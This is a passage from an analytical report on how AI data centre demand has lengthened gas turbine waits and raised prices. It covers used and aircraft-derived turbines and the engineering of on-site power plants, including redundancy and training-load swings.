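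GE Vernova has around 100 gas equipment customers in 25 countries, and about a fifth of them are data centre operators. The order book depends on AI more than that share suggests, because utilities also buy turbines to serve data centres. For example, utilities and independent companies are building 17.5 GW of gas plants for Amazon alone.

The current boom may be safer than the last two because, as EPRI's column argues, demand now comes from factories, electrification and ageing power plants as well as AI. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, said in November that the effect would be "limited" if some projected demand failed to appear (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). The argument is fairly convincing outside the United States. In PJM, however, nearly all the forecast growth in peak demand comes from data centres, so many utilities there would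 need far fewer turbines if AI companies cut their plans.

### Why estimates of the wait disagree

The Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* put the wait for a new gas turbine at up to seven years, compared with two or three before demand rose. Other estimates are much shorter.

| Source of the estimate | Wait | Machines |
|---|---|---|
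| Siemens Energy, August 2026 | 3 years or more | Its own new orders |
| GE Vernova, December 2026 | 3 to 6 years (slots in 2030, 2031 and 2032) | Its own new contracts |
| Wood Mackenzie, for 2025 | Almost 5 years on average | All gas turbines |
| EPRI, March 2026 | More than 5 years | Large turbines |
| EPRI, March 2026 | 18 to 36 months | Smaller turbines |
| Kawasaki, September 2026 | About 5 years | Small and medium turbines |
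| Department of Energy, request with a January 2026 deadline | Up to 7 years | All gas turbines |

Estimates of the wait differ partly because they start counting at different points. If a utility reserves a slot in 2026, signs a firm order in 2028 and receives the turbine in 2031, the wait is five years from the reservation but three from the firm order. Manufacturers can also have a slot open in 2030 for one model while another is full until 2032, so the shortest wait is less than the average.

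At its shipping rate in the quarter to June, 6 GW, Siemens Energy would need 2.9 years to deliver the 69 GW in its queue, which is consistent with its figure of three years or more. GE Vernova's queue would take longer to clear at any output it is likely to reach soon. For smaller machines, the EPRI and Kawasaki figures differ too widely for either to be a safe guide to the whole market.

A developer who orders a large turbine in December 2026 can reasonably expect delivery between 2030 and 2032. A combined-cycle plant would start about two years after delivery. Simple-cycle operation could begin sooner if the site and its grid equipment are ready.

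### What a turbine costs

Prices are hard to compare because some cover only the turbine and its generator, while others cover a finished plant. The price of a finished simple-cycle plant also includes foundations, exhaust equipment, transformers and construction. A combined-cycle plant needs steam equipment as well, so it costs more per kilowatt.

Average "gas turbine prices" rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to EPRI's column. These are almost certainly prices for whole plants. Homer City, a complete combined-cycle plant, has a budget of $10 billion for about 4.4 GW, or about $2,270 per kilowatt, and a turbine alone would cost far less. An analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for US orders, which Strazik accepted in October 2025 as a fair illustration of the market, probably also covers whole plants.

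Manufacturers' prices have risen more slowly than EPRI's figures. Tsukui said in September that Mitsubishi's contract prices were about 20% higher than a year earlier. If the turbine makes up a quarter of a plant that costs $2,500 per kilowatt, a 20% rise in the turbine's price adds only $125 per kilowatt, or 5% of the total. Most of the increase EPRI found must therefore come from labour, construction firms and other equipment, or from buyers who pay extra for early delivery.

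In October GE Vernova said that orders were costing over 20% more than in the last quarter of 2025 and that the 2026 average price per kilowatt would be nearly 50% above the 2025 average, according to ServerNews. The two figures are compatible because prices were already rising during 2025, which put the last quarter above that year's average. In December Strazik gave a like-for-like rise of 10 to 20% since the end of 2025, so part of the increase reported in October probably reflects changes in what customers buy.

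AI companies can absorb these increases far more easily than utilities, which usually have to justify their costs to state regulators. An extra $1,000 per kilowatt adds $1 billion to the cost of a 1 GW plant. At the illustrative revenue of $20 billion a year per gigawatt, that equals about 18 days of revenue. An AI company would therefore gain from paying the higher price if it got the plant even a month earlier.

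### New factories and new manufacturers

GE Vernova expects to have installed about 80% of the equipment for its 30 GW goal by the end of 2027. New machines usually take another six to twelve months to reach their planned output, so most of the increase should come from 2028 onwards. Strazik said the company was not capping its output at 30 GW. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity to make large turbines between the 2024 and 2030 financial years and will spend more than ¥100 billion (about $635 million) on factories in Japan and the United States.

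Siemens Energy is expanding too. It aims to increase revenue by an average of 12 to 14% a year until 2030, according to Reuters' *Siemens Energy erfreut Anleger mit Dividenden-Sprung* (2026). Growth of 13% a year would raise revenue by about 63% in four years, but the target covers grid equipment and wind turbines as well as gas, and part of the growth will come from higher prices.

These plans depend on the foundries and forges expanding at the same pace. GE Vernova's new machine tools can finish more parts only if the company gets more castings, and some of the new alloy capacity will not open until 2030. The manufacturers' targets are therefore uncertain, even where the money is committed.

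The shortage has also created openings for smaller manufacturers. Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that makes its own large forgings, sells a 380 MW turbine. Pandey and colleagues reported an order for five of these machines, totalling 1.9 GW, to supply xAI. The order is large for one AI company but only about 2% of the world's orders in 2025. Italy's Ansaldo Energia sells large turbines based on Alstom designs, which it acquired because European regulators made GE give up part of the Alstom business it was buying. Both companies have far fewer machines in service than the three leaders, so lenders and insurers may want more evidence of reliability before they back a plant.

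Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, announced a 42 MW turbine based on its engine in December 2025. Crusoe, which develops AI data centres, was the launch customer and agreed to buy 29 machines, or about 1.2 GW, with deliveries due to begin in 2027. That deal has since ended. Boom still has to finish the turbine, build a factory and find customers willing to buy the first units. Instrumental points out that Boom also needs cast blades, so it faces the same bottleneck as the larger companies.

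### When the wait might shorten

Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Analysts at the bank Jefferies expect it to continue. Wood Mackenzie predicted in February 2026 that lead times would start to fall by 2027 as new factory capacity opened, and later predicted that demand would peak in 2026, according to Utility Dive. SemiAnalysis also expects a peak in orders, but thinks it will be temporary.

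GE Vernova's projections support the idea of a peak in new orders. The company expects to sign 15 to 20 GW in the last quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to between 67 and 72 GW. To reach 150 GW by the end of 2027 while delivering 20 GW or more, it would need to sign only about 35 to 40 GW that year. Strazik described 150 GW as a minimum, so orders may fall by less than this, and he warned that they can come in unevenly.

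But the queue will shorten only if orders drop below output, and at 35 to 40 GW they would still be well above it. According to Strazik, GE Vernova would be effectively sold out through 2032 once it had 150 GW under contract. A buyer in December 2026 can still find slots in 2030, about four years away, while a buyer in December 2027 might have to wait until 2033. Waits at the largest manufacturer therefore look likely to lengthen during 2027, contrary to Wood Mackenzie's forecast. The average wait across all manufacturers could still fall if Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi and the smaller companies expand faster than their orders grow.

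A sharp cut in AI spending would shorten the wait sooner than any new factory. Customers who had reserved turbines would withdraw, and the remaining buyers would move up the queue. This happened after 2001, when cancelled projects left unused turbines for sale.

If AI spending continues to grow, manufacturers will have few turbines left to sell for delivery before 2030. Goldman Sachs expects US data centre demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. That 35 GW increase is close to everything GE Vernova could build for the whole world in the same two years. Developers who need power in 2027 or 2028 therefore have to take over someone else's place in the queue, buy a used machine or choose a different kind of generator.

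## Used turbines and converted jet engines

A developer who cannot wait until 2030 for a new turbine can look for an existing machine. In November 2026 Reuters reported that utilities and data centre companies were searching the world for second-hand turbines, restarting idle ones and ordering generators made from old jet engines. Aurora Tenorio, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told the agency that a new gas turbine takes six years on average to reach a US buyer.

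| Source | What the buyer gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Used industrial turbines | A machine from a factory or power plant, dismantled and moved | Wear and missing records |
| Unused turbines from cancelled projects | A new machine that has sat in storage | Few exist |
| Mothballed units | A generator that its owner shut down but preserved | It may be far from the data centre |
| Retired aircraft engines | An engine rebuilt to drive a generator | Specialist workshops have queues too |

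Moving a turbine that still runs elsewhere adds nothing to total supply, because the old site loses what the new one gains. The other three sources do add capacity. Restarting a mothballed unit is often the simplest option, since it still has its foundations, gas supply and grid connection. Its owner may need only to replace seals, repair corrosion and update the controls. However, a data centre in another state gains little from the restart. According to Reuters, nobody has a reliable estimate of how much capacity the second-hand market supplies. Restarts are probably the hardest to count.

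### Moving a turbine to a new site

A crew has to dismantle a used turbine, ship it, overhaul it and install it on new foundations. The buyer also has to check that it matches the frequency of the local grid, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe and most of Asia. The largest turbines turn their generators directly, at a speed that matches one frequency, so a large European machine won't work in Texas. Many smaller turbines drive the generator through a gearbox, and a different gearbox can adapt them.

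At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated that buying a used or refurbished industrial turbine cut the wait to under a year, compared with one to three years for a new one of similar size. Their example was Fermi America, which is developing the Project Matador campus near Amarillo, Texas.

Fermi bought three used Frame 6B turbines, a GE design, from an industrial site in New Jersey, according to Thomas. Together they produce 135 MW, or more than 200 MW if Fermi converts them to combined cycle. It also bought six Siemens SGT-800 turbines, still in their crates, left over from another company's project. The Siemens package is rated at 478 MW, including a steam turbine. The gas turbines alone produce nearly 300 MW, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Backs Fermi’s Four Texas Reactors* (2026), a reposted blog article. Fermi expected a little over 400 MW from the whole package at its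 Amarillo site, because the site is about 1,100 metres above sea level and turbines take in less air where the air is thinner.

These purchases did not bring power quickly. In November 2025 Fermi promised 1 GW by late 2026, but by August 2026 it was promising about 200 MW within six months. By the end of September it had put none of its own equipment into service, and it now expects first power in mid-2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Returns To Fermi As Reactor Timelines Slip Further Away* (2026). That is about two years after it bought its first turbines.

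Much of the delay probably came from a lack of customers. A prospective tenant withdrew from a $150 million construction agreement in December 2025, and a lease with the cloud company TensorWave ended in November 2026 before closing. Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) describes a new customer, which the Financial Times identified as Amazon. The customer will prepay $200 million towards 600 MW from 2027, but the companies have not yet signed a final lease.

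Mobile turbines can be moved much faster. New Fortress Energy, a gas company, agreed in late 2026 to lease ten that it already held, with a combined output of up to 300 MW, to a US company for five years. Offshore Energy's *Multi-year US deal brings liquidity boost to New Fortress Energy* (2026) reports that deliveries will finish in the first quarter of 2027. New Fortress has not named the customer, which may not be a data centre company.

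### What second-hand machines cost

Brokers and analysts gave Reuters these prices:

| Machine | Price per MW | Who gave the price |
|---|---|---|
| New turbine | $2 million to $2.5 million | Aurora Energy Research |
| Used turbine, well maintained | $1.5 million to $1.7 million | Origin Partners |
| Refurbished turbine | About $1.3 million | Origin Partners |
| Two used 14.5 MW units made by Solar Turbines | About $0.43 million | ReflowX |
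| Similar units, new | About $1.2 million | ReflowX |

Judging by the first two rows, a used turbine costs about 30% less than a new one, but the real saving may be smaller. Aurora's range is close to the price of a complete power plant, including construction, while the brokers were probably quoting for machines alone. The new Solar units fit this explanation, since they cost $35 million for 29 MW, about half of Aurora's figure. A buyer of a used machine also has to pay for transport, installation and perhaps an overhaul. Oddly, refurbished turbines cost less than used ones. Reuters does not explain why, but Origin Partners may have had older or smaller machines in mind.

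The two Solar units give the cleanest comparison because the used and new machines are similar. They sold for $12.5 million, which was $22.5 million less than new ones that would have taken five years to arrive. The time saved is worth far more to an AI company than the discount, because 29 MW would bring in about $580 million a year at the illustrative rate of $20 billion per gigawatt per year.

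### How an aircraft engine becomes a generator

Most modern airliners use turbofan engines. The core of a turbofan works much like the gas turbine in a power plant. A separate turbine behind the core takes more energy from the hot gas and turns a large fan at the front, which produces most of the thrust. A power plant needs no thrust, so companies that convert these engines keep the core and generate electricity with the energy that once turned the fan.

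The work starts with the engine's records, in which airlines log its running hours, flights and replaced parts. Technicians then look inside with a small camera, take the engine apart, search for cracks and measure the wear. They replace damaged blades, seals and bearings, and can combine good sections from different engines. *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers* (Pope, 2026) describes how the British company AerFin bought three engines to break up for parts, but returned one to service by fitting it with two sections from another.

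Next, the technicians remove the fan and its casing. They either fit a new power turbine behind the core or adapt the one that drove the fan, then connect its shaft to a generator. On a 60-hertz grid, a common type of generator has to spin at 3,600 revolutions per minute, and a faster shaft needs a gearbox. GE Vernova's LM6000, which comes from the CF6 engine family, runs at 3,600, so it doesn't need one.

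The engine then needs a new fuel system, because its injectors spray jet fuel and most data centres will burn natural gas. It also needs controls for nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in a very hot flame. Injecting purified water cools the flame, so less NOx forms. In selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment then sprays ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst turns most of the remaining NOx into nitrogen and water.

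ProEnergy, which converts jet engines in Missouri, uses both methods. Its *EPC Budgetary Proposal* (2026) estimates NOx at 2.5 parts per million when burning gas, with up to 10 parts per million of unused ammonia escaping. These figures apply only when the turbine runs at half its maximum output or more.

Finally, workers mount the engine in an enclosure with air filters, lubrication and controls, and test it. ProEnergy can run a complete unit at full speed and full load before shipping it. FTAI Aviation, a New York company that repairs and leases jet engines, tested its first design in an engine test cell in Montreal for about five months. It then moved the tests to Miami, where the engine drives a generator.

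### ProEnergy's 50 MW units

ProEnergy says it spent seven years and $115 million on its PE6000 programme. The company overhauls the core of the CF6-80C2, a GE engine used on the Boeing 747, and adds new parts of its own design. The PE6000 produces about 50 MW and works with the same enclosure as the LM6000, which had become scarce. ProEnergy can therefore put either engine into a standard plant.

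In April 2026 ProEnergy (2026) announced that Crusoe, the AI data centre developer, had ordered 13 units totalling 650 MW. ProEnergy promised delivery by summer 2027. Thomas found permits that list 13 ProEnergy units for Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, alongside seven turbines from Dynamis Power Solutions. The 20 turbines total 933 MW, an average of about 47 MW each.

Output also falls in hot weather, when data centres need the most cooling. ProEnergy estimates that one unit delivers 49.8 MW at 15°C but 45.8 MW at 32°C, even with a spray of water to cool the incoming air. At 32°C, Crusoe's 13 units would produce about 595 MW.

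ProEnergy's earlier sales probably already include Crusoe's order. The company had sold at least 21 converted turbines for two data centre projects by October 2025, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Pope cites a New York Times report that xAI has installed eight converted aircraft turbines in Mississippi, and Thomas lists permits for ProEnergy units at xAI's Colossus 2. Those eight turbines and Crusoe's 13 add up to 21. Thomas's total for ProEnergy's data centre equipment, 1,050 MW, also equals 21 units of 50 MW.

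New customers now have to wait for these machines as well. In a March 2026 proposal to Maritime Electric, a Canadian utility that wanted two units, ProEnergy said it could have both ready to ship by September 2028, two and a half years later, and the plant finished by July 2029. That is still quicker than getting a large new turbine, but too late for a site that opens in 2027.

ProEnergy also sold two running plants in Texas in April 2026, with a combined capacity of 768 MW, for $768 million, or $1 million per MW (ProEnergy, 2026). It had built them between 2021 and 2023. The buyer, a Texas cooperative, paid less per megawatt for working power stations than Origin Partners quotes for a used turbine. The two prices may differ because data centre developers pay extra for machines they can move to their own sites. ProEnergy will continue to earn money from running and maintaining the plants.

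### FTAI's 25 MW units

FTAI started with a more common engine, the CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Manufacturers built more than 22,000 of them, and FTAI's own fleet has more than 1,000, according to FTAI Aviation's *The Launch of FTAI Power*. Its generator, the Mod-1, produces 23 MW continuously and 25 MW at peak. FTAI says crews can install one in less than two weeks. By November 2026 it had contracts to deliver more than 100 in the United States and Canada in 2027 and 2028, according to Pope.

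The largest known contract is with an unnamed cloud company. FTAI Aviation's *FTAI Announces $1.465 Billion Gas Turbine Generator Set Order* (2026) does not give the number of units, but at $1.3 million to $2.5 million per MW, that sum would buy roughly 0.6 to 1.1 GW, or 25 to 50 units. Deliveries will continue through November 2027. The customer paid an advance at signing and will pay the rest as FTAI reaches production and testing milestones. If the machines produce less than promised, the price falls by up to 10% of the equipment's value.

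FTAI sells the Mod-1 through a joint venture with Jereh, a Chinese oilfield equipment maker that handles the packaging. Jereh already had customers in this market. Yicai Global's *China’s Jereh Gains by Limit on USD1.5 Billion Turbine Generator Order* reports that a US subsidiary of Jereh signed six turbine generator contracts, worth over $1.1 billion, with data centre or AI companies between November 2025 and April 2026. Several were with the customer behind the $1.465 billion order.

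FTAI had not delivered a Mod-1 when it spoke to investors in July 2026. FTAI Aviation's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records a target of 100 units for 2027, but the company's profit forecast for that year assumed substantially fewer. FTAI expected the power business to earn $450 million to $750 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and used the lower figure as its guidance. If the top of the range corresponds to 100 units and each earns the same amount, the bottom corresponds to about 60. The company aimed to make its first deliveries by the end of 2026, but its president, David Moreno, said it was safer to expect them in 2027.

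The first Mod-1s may need additional pollution controls to get permits in some places. In July, FTAI still listed selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and a combined-cycle version as planned improvements.

### Wear, fuel and spare parts

Tenorio warned in the Reuters analysis that overhauled turbines can have unclear maintenance histories, little life left and weak long-term servicing. Age alone is a poor guide to a turbine's condition. One that ran for a few hundred hours a year as a backup may have almost all its life left, while another of the same age may have run continuously on poor fuel. Without records, the buyer has to pay for a full inspection or risk a breakdown.

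Generating power continuously wears an engine differently from flying. Each flight heats and cools the metal once, and this cycle slowly opens cracks, so airlines replace many rotating parts after a set number of flights. A generator that runs for months without stopping goes through few cycles, so FTAI argues that an engine can work in passenger aircraft, then in cargo aircraft that fly less, and finally in a power plant. But a generator spends far more hours near full output than an airliner, and long periods at high temperature gradually stretch the blades.

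Evidence on continuous running is still limited. Utilities have used generators derived from jet engines for decades, but mostly for short periods of high demand. FTAI's chief executive, Joe Adams, said that some engines built 50 years ago are still used for this. By 2023 the first PE6000 installed in Houston had run for 750 hours, about a month of continuous use at a data centre. It has had time to run for longer since then, and its design is close to that of the well-established LM6000. FTAI's Mod-1 is newer and has less operating experience.

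A breakdown would also cost an AI company much more than the supplier would pay in compensation. ProEnergy offered Maritime Electric $25,000 for each day that its roughly 100 MW plant was late, up to 10% of the contract price. If a data centre earns $20 billion a year per gigawatt, a 100 MW one would lose about $5.5 million of revenue a day, so its owner would do better to buy spare units than to rely on the contract.

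Lower efficiency matters less. The PE6000 converts about 39% of the heat in its fuel into electricity, compared with about 60% for a combined-cycle plant. Supplying 1 GW all year with PE6000s would take about $120 million more gas, at $4 per million British thermal units. That is a little over two days of revenue at the same $20 billion a year. The site would also need a bigger gas supply, which is harder to arrange than the extra money.

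Spare parts are a greater concern because airlines need the same ones. On FTAI's July call, Morgan Stanley's Kristine Liwag said GE had described its workshops as 40% oversubscribed for engine services in 2026. FTAI said the supply of CFM56 engines was constrained because airlines were keeping aircraft longer. FTAI Aviation's *FTAI and United Airlines Expand Engine Exchange Program to CFM56-7B* (2026) describes an agreement to supply United with working engines and buy the worn-out ones, which then go to FTAI's workshops.

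Converting a retired jet engine avoids part of the blade shortage because the engine already has its blades, but replacement blades have to come from the same kinds of foundries that supply new turbines. The Federal Aviation Administration does not regulate parts used on the ground, so FTAI can fit cheaper parts from other manufacturers or change the design without the approval it would need for an aircraft.

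### Military engines in the Arizona desert

The US Air Force stores retired aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, a site known as the Boneyard. The US Energy Information Administration's *Air power* (2026) estimates that their engines could provide up to 40,000 MW, about 10% more than all the power plants in Arizona. The agency used a March 2025 inventory of about 4,000 aircraft and divided the engines by type.

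| Engine type | Typical use | Potential capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Turbofan | Large transport and other jet aircraft | About 32,000 MW |
| Turboprop | Propeller aircraft such as the C-130 | Up to 7,300 MW |
| Turboshaft | Helicopters | About 1,600 MW |

To estimate the turbofans' output, the agency compared GE's CF6 aircraft engine with the LM6000 generator derived from it. For the helicopter engines it used the manufacturers' ratings. The base's 65 MH-60 Seahawks, for example, each have two 1.2 MW engines and could together supply 156 MW. The agency left out turbojets, an older and very inefficient design, and turbofans with afterburners, which are built differently from the engines normally used to generate electricity.

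The agency calls its figure theoretical capacity and does not claim that anyone could deploy it. It assumed that every aircraft still had its engines, with no parts removed. The aircraft have been retired for more than a decade on average, and the condition of their engines is unclear. The military may also want them. According to the U.S. Department of War, many of the stored aircraft return to duty or are sold, and others supply valuable and sometimes rare parts.

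The helicopter engines are also small, averaging less than 1.5 MW, and the agency thinks that converting them might cost more than the capacity is worth. Ordinary diesel generators of that size would probably be much more efficient. The turbofans are more promising, but 32,000 MW is equivalent to about 1,400 of FTAI's units, which would take 14 years to build at its target of 100 a year, even if all the engines were sound. The Boneyard is therefore unlikely to add much by 2028.

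### What known orders could add by 2028

The orders with published figures add up to about 4.3 GW:

| Supplier or owner | Machines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| FTAI | 100 units at 23 MW | 2,300 MW |
| ProEnergy | 21 units at 50 MW | 1,050 MW |
| Fermi America | Three used and six unused turbines, including the Siemens steam turbine | 613 MW |
| New Fortress Energy | Ten mobile turbines | 300 MW |
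| Total | | 4,263 MW |

Several of these figures are probably higher than the capacity US data centres will get. Some of FTAI's units will go to Canada, and its deliveries could slip. New Fortress's customer may use the turbines for something else, and Fermi's machines will produce less than their rated output because of Amarillo's altitude. But the total also leaves out private sales, mothballed units and Fermi's later purchases, whose mix of new and used machines is unclear. Actual additions could reasonably be from 3 to 6 GW.

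If xAI's eight turbines are ProEnergy's and already running, about 3.9 GW of the known total would arrive in 2027 and 2028. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US data centre demand will grow by about 17.5 GW a year, or 35 GW over two years, so these machines would cover about 11% of the growth. The share would be smaller if demand grows faster. Jefferies analysts estimate US data centres' demand for turbines at nearly 17 GW in 2026 and think it could more than triple by 2028.

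Noor Qureshi of the research firm Enverus told Reuters that the second-hand market has little excess supply and is unlikely to offset a meaningful share of the delays. The known orders support that view for the country as a whole. Jefferies expects worldwide demand for turbines in 2028 to exceed manufacturing capacity by 42 GW, about ten times the total above. Qureshi also said that air permits and grid access cause separate delays, which buying a used turbine does not shorten.

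The market matters much more to an individual developer. Crusoe's 650 MW would be enough to power one of the largest sites now operating, and it should arrive years before a heavy-duty turbine ordered on the same day. Second-hand and converted machines could also make up a large part of on-site power, which Thomas put at about 2 GW in mid-2026 and expects to reach between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027.

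Conversions have the most room to grow, because leftover turbines in crates will run out. An analyst on FTAI's July call noted that the company's presentation projected multiples of its 2027 output in later years. If FTAI produced 300 units a year, it would add 6.9 GW a year, more than a third of Goldman Sachs' yearly growth figure. It would need airlines willing to give up 300 engines a year, and its workshops can currently build about 100 generators a year alongside their airline work.

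## Building a power plant at the data centre

Besides a turbine or a converted jet engine, an on-site power plant needs spare machines, switchgear, a gas supply and equipment that keeps the voltage and frequency steady. Without a grid connection, the plant has to provide all of its own backup and stability, a job that hundreds of power stations share on a regional grid.

### Which machines developers can buy

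Utilities usually look for the machine that will produce the cheapest electricity over several decades, while AI companies mostly want the one that arrives first. Pandey and colleagues found that suppliers that are still taking orders and can deliver soon tend to win contracts, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. Most figures in the table below are theirs and date from the end of 2025. The figures for the cost of combined-cycle plants and the fuel use of engines come from Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026).

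| Equipment | Unit size | Installed cost per kW | Lead time | Installation | Start to full output | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes | About 39% |
| Industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | Weeks for small units | About 20 minutes | Lower than aeroderivative |
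| High-speed engine | 3 to 5 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted | 10 minutes or less | 38 to 43% |
| Medium-speed engine | 7 to 20 MW | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months | About 10 minutes | 38 to 43% |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW packages | $3,000 to $4,000 | As little as 3 months, installed | Weeks | Not published | 49 to 57% |
| Heavy-duty combined cycle | 400 MW or more | $2,300 to $2,500 | 4 to 6 years | About 2 years | 30 minutes or more | About 60% |

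The lead times given for smaller turbines probably understate the current wait. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reported in September that turbine makers were sold out until after 2030. Utilities want the same turbines but buy far fewer reciprocating engines, so AI developers have turned to those engines.

A reciprocating engine works like a car engine. Gas burns in cylinders and pushes pistons, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. High-speed engines turn at about 1,500 revolutions per minute, and some are closely related to the diesel generators that data centres already keep for backup. Medium-speed engines turn at about 750 and also power ships. Rabobank assumes that an engine needs 8,000 to 9,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 BTU,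 so the engine turns 38 to 43% of the gas's energy into electricity.

Engines run at 600 to 700°C, far cooler than large turbines, and manufacturers can make most of their parts from cast iron, ordinary steel and aluminium. Engines therefore don't need the single-crystal blades that are in short supply, so their makers can expand production faster than turbine makers can. INNIO, the Austrian maker of Jenbacher engines, expects its output to rise from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Caterpillar plans to make nearly three times as many large engines as in 2024.

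Fuel cells generate electricity without a flame, by passing oxygen ions through a ceramic layer to combine with hydrogen from natural gas. This also releases water and carbon dioxide but little other pollution, so fuel cells usually need simpler air permits. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, has to replace its cells every five or six years, and at the end of 2025 the largest plants using them were only tens of megawatts. Thomas puts Bloom's output at 1 GW a year in mid-2026, with a target of 2 GW by the end of the year. Bloom's agreement with the cloud company Oracle covers up to 2.8 GW, so a large new customer is unlikely to get power in three months.

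Heavy-duty turbines take so long to arrive that some developers plan to start with small machines and keep them as backup once a combined-cycle plant is ready.

### Spare machines for a 200 MW site

A power plant that serves a data centre needs more machines than the load requires, because some will be broken or under maintenance. Engineers call a plant N+1 if it can lose one machine and still meet demand, and N+1+1 if it can do so while another is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues compare two ways to supply a site that draws 200 MW including cooling.

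| | Engines | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 26 of 11 MW | 9 of 30 MW |
| Total capacity | 286 MW | 270 MW |
| Normal operation | 23 running at 79% | 7 running at 95% |
| Spare or under maintenance | 3 | 2 |
| After one failure | 22 running at 83% | A spare starts, and 7 run at 95% |
| Fewest machines that can supply 200 MW | 19 | 7 |
| Machines that can be out at once | 7 | 2 |

When an engine fails, the other 22 can make up the loss by each producing slightly more power. When a turbine fails, the remaining six can produce only 180 MW, so the site is 20 MW short until a spare starts. If the spare takes ten minutes to start, a battery would have to supply about 3.3 MWh, or the data centre could slow some of its computers.

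The difference is larger during maintenance. If each machine is broken 3% of the time, independently of the others, then with one turbine under maintenance, the chance that at least two of the other eight are broken is about 2.2%. With three engines under maintenance, the site falls short only if at least five of the other 23 are broken, which has a chance of about 0.05%. Real failures are less independent, since bad fuel or extreme heat can affect every machine at once.

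At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the engines would cost $486 million to $572 million and the turbines $459 million to $540 million. The engines also need more maintenance. If crews service each one every 2,000 running hours, 23 engines need about 100 services a year. Turbines lose output in a hot climate, so the site might need 10 or 11 of them there, which would remove their price advantage.

Larger turbines need proportionally more spare capacity. A 200 MW site supplied by a single 400 MW turbine would need a second one as backup, bringing the total to 800 MW. A grid connection or a set of smaller machines could provide the backup instead, although the developer may not be able to get a grid connection.

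The US grid was available 99.93% of the time on average over the ten years to 2025, or about six hours of outages a year. Some on-site projects aim for 99% or 99.9% before they have a grid connection, which would mean about 88 or 9 hours of outages a year. AI training can cope with outages better than a service for users can, because training software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save.

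### Why training loads swing within seconds

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work through each step together, calculating and then exchanging results before the next step begins. They draw close to full power while they calculate and less while they wait for data, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with each step. It drops further when the run stops to save its progress or crashes. A site that answers millions of unrelated user requests has a smoother load because the requests start and stop at different times.

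At Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A 20 MW jump is 0.02% of demand on a 100 GW grid, but 10% on a 200 MW site disconnected from the grid. Repeated jumps also wear out the shaft between a turbine and its generator by twisting it back and forth.

When demand jumps, the extra energy at first comes from the spinning parts of the generators, so they slow down. On a 60-hertz system, the frequency changes at this rate:

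change in hertz per second = 60 × power mismatch (MW) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines, in megajoules)

If the running turbines store 600 megajoules and demand jumps by 20 MW, the frequency falls by 1 hertz per second until the turbines burn more gas. They can't adjust quickly enough when the load changes several times a second, so developers add equipment that reacts faster.

- **Batteries** discharge when demand rises above its average and recharge when it falls below, so the turbines see an almost steady load. They respond within milliseconds and can also cover a failed generator for a few hours.
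- **Flywheels** are heavy spinning wheels that add stored energy. A flywheel with another 600 megajoules would halve the fall in frequency, to 0.5 hertz per second. They can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds.
- **Synchronous condensers** are generators that spin freely with no engine driving them. They steady the voltage and add a few seconds of stored energy, but cannot replace a generator that has stopped.

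A site without a grid connection also has to produce its own fault current, the surge that flows during a short circuit and triggers circuit breakers to open. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current in a fault, while the electronics in batteries, solar farms and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. If an off-grid site has only batteries and fuel cells, the surge may be too weak to trip an ordinary breaker. Synchronous condensers also supply fault current, which is one reason to combine them with batteries.

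Batteries also help turbines stay within their emissions limits. The low-pollution burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades. If a training run stopped and there was no battery to absorb the extra power, the turbines might have to drop below that level.

Companies use different combinations. VoltaGrid, which supplies power to data centres from gas engines, adds synchronous condensers. The Norwegian company Bergen Engines sells its engines with flywheels, and xAI uses Tesla's Megapack batteries. Liberty Energy, another on-site power company, said in July 2026 that the battery capacity at its data centre projects averaged half the gas capacity. Bloom's fuel cells rely on supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Bloom would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors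 for the 2.45 GW fuel cell plant planned for OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The largest existing installation they mention is 58 MW, so the design is untested near that scale.

### Bridge power at Colossus and Abilene

xAI brought gas generators to Colossus 1 in June 2024 and had the first GPUs running by early September. It rented much of the equipment instead of ordering it from a factory, including 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid. In 2025 the site got a 150 MW grid connection and another 150 MW of Megapacks for backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. The site has since grown. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) put its IT power at 340 MW in June 2026, more than twice that first grid supply, and Anthropic had agreed to use all of it.

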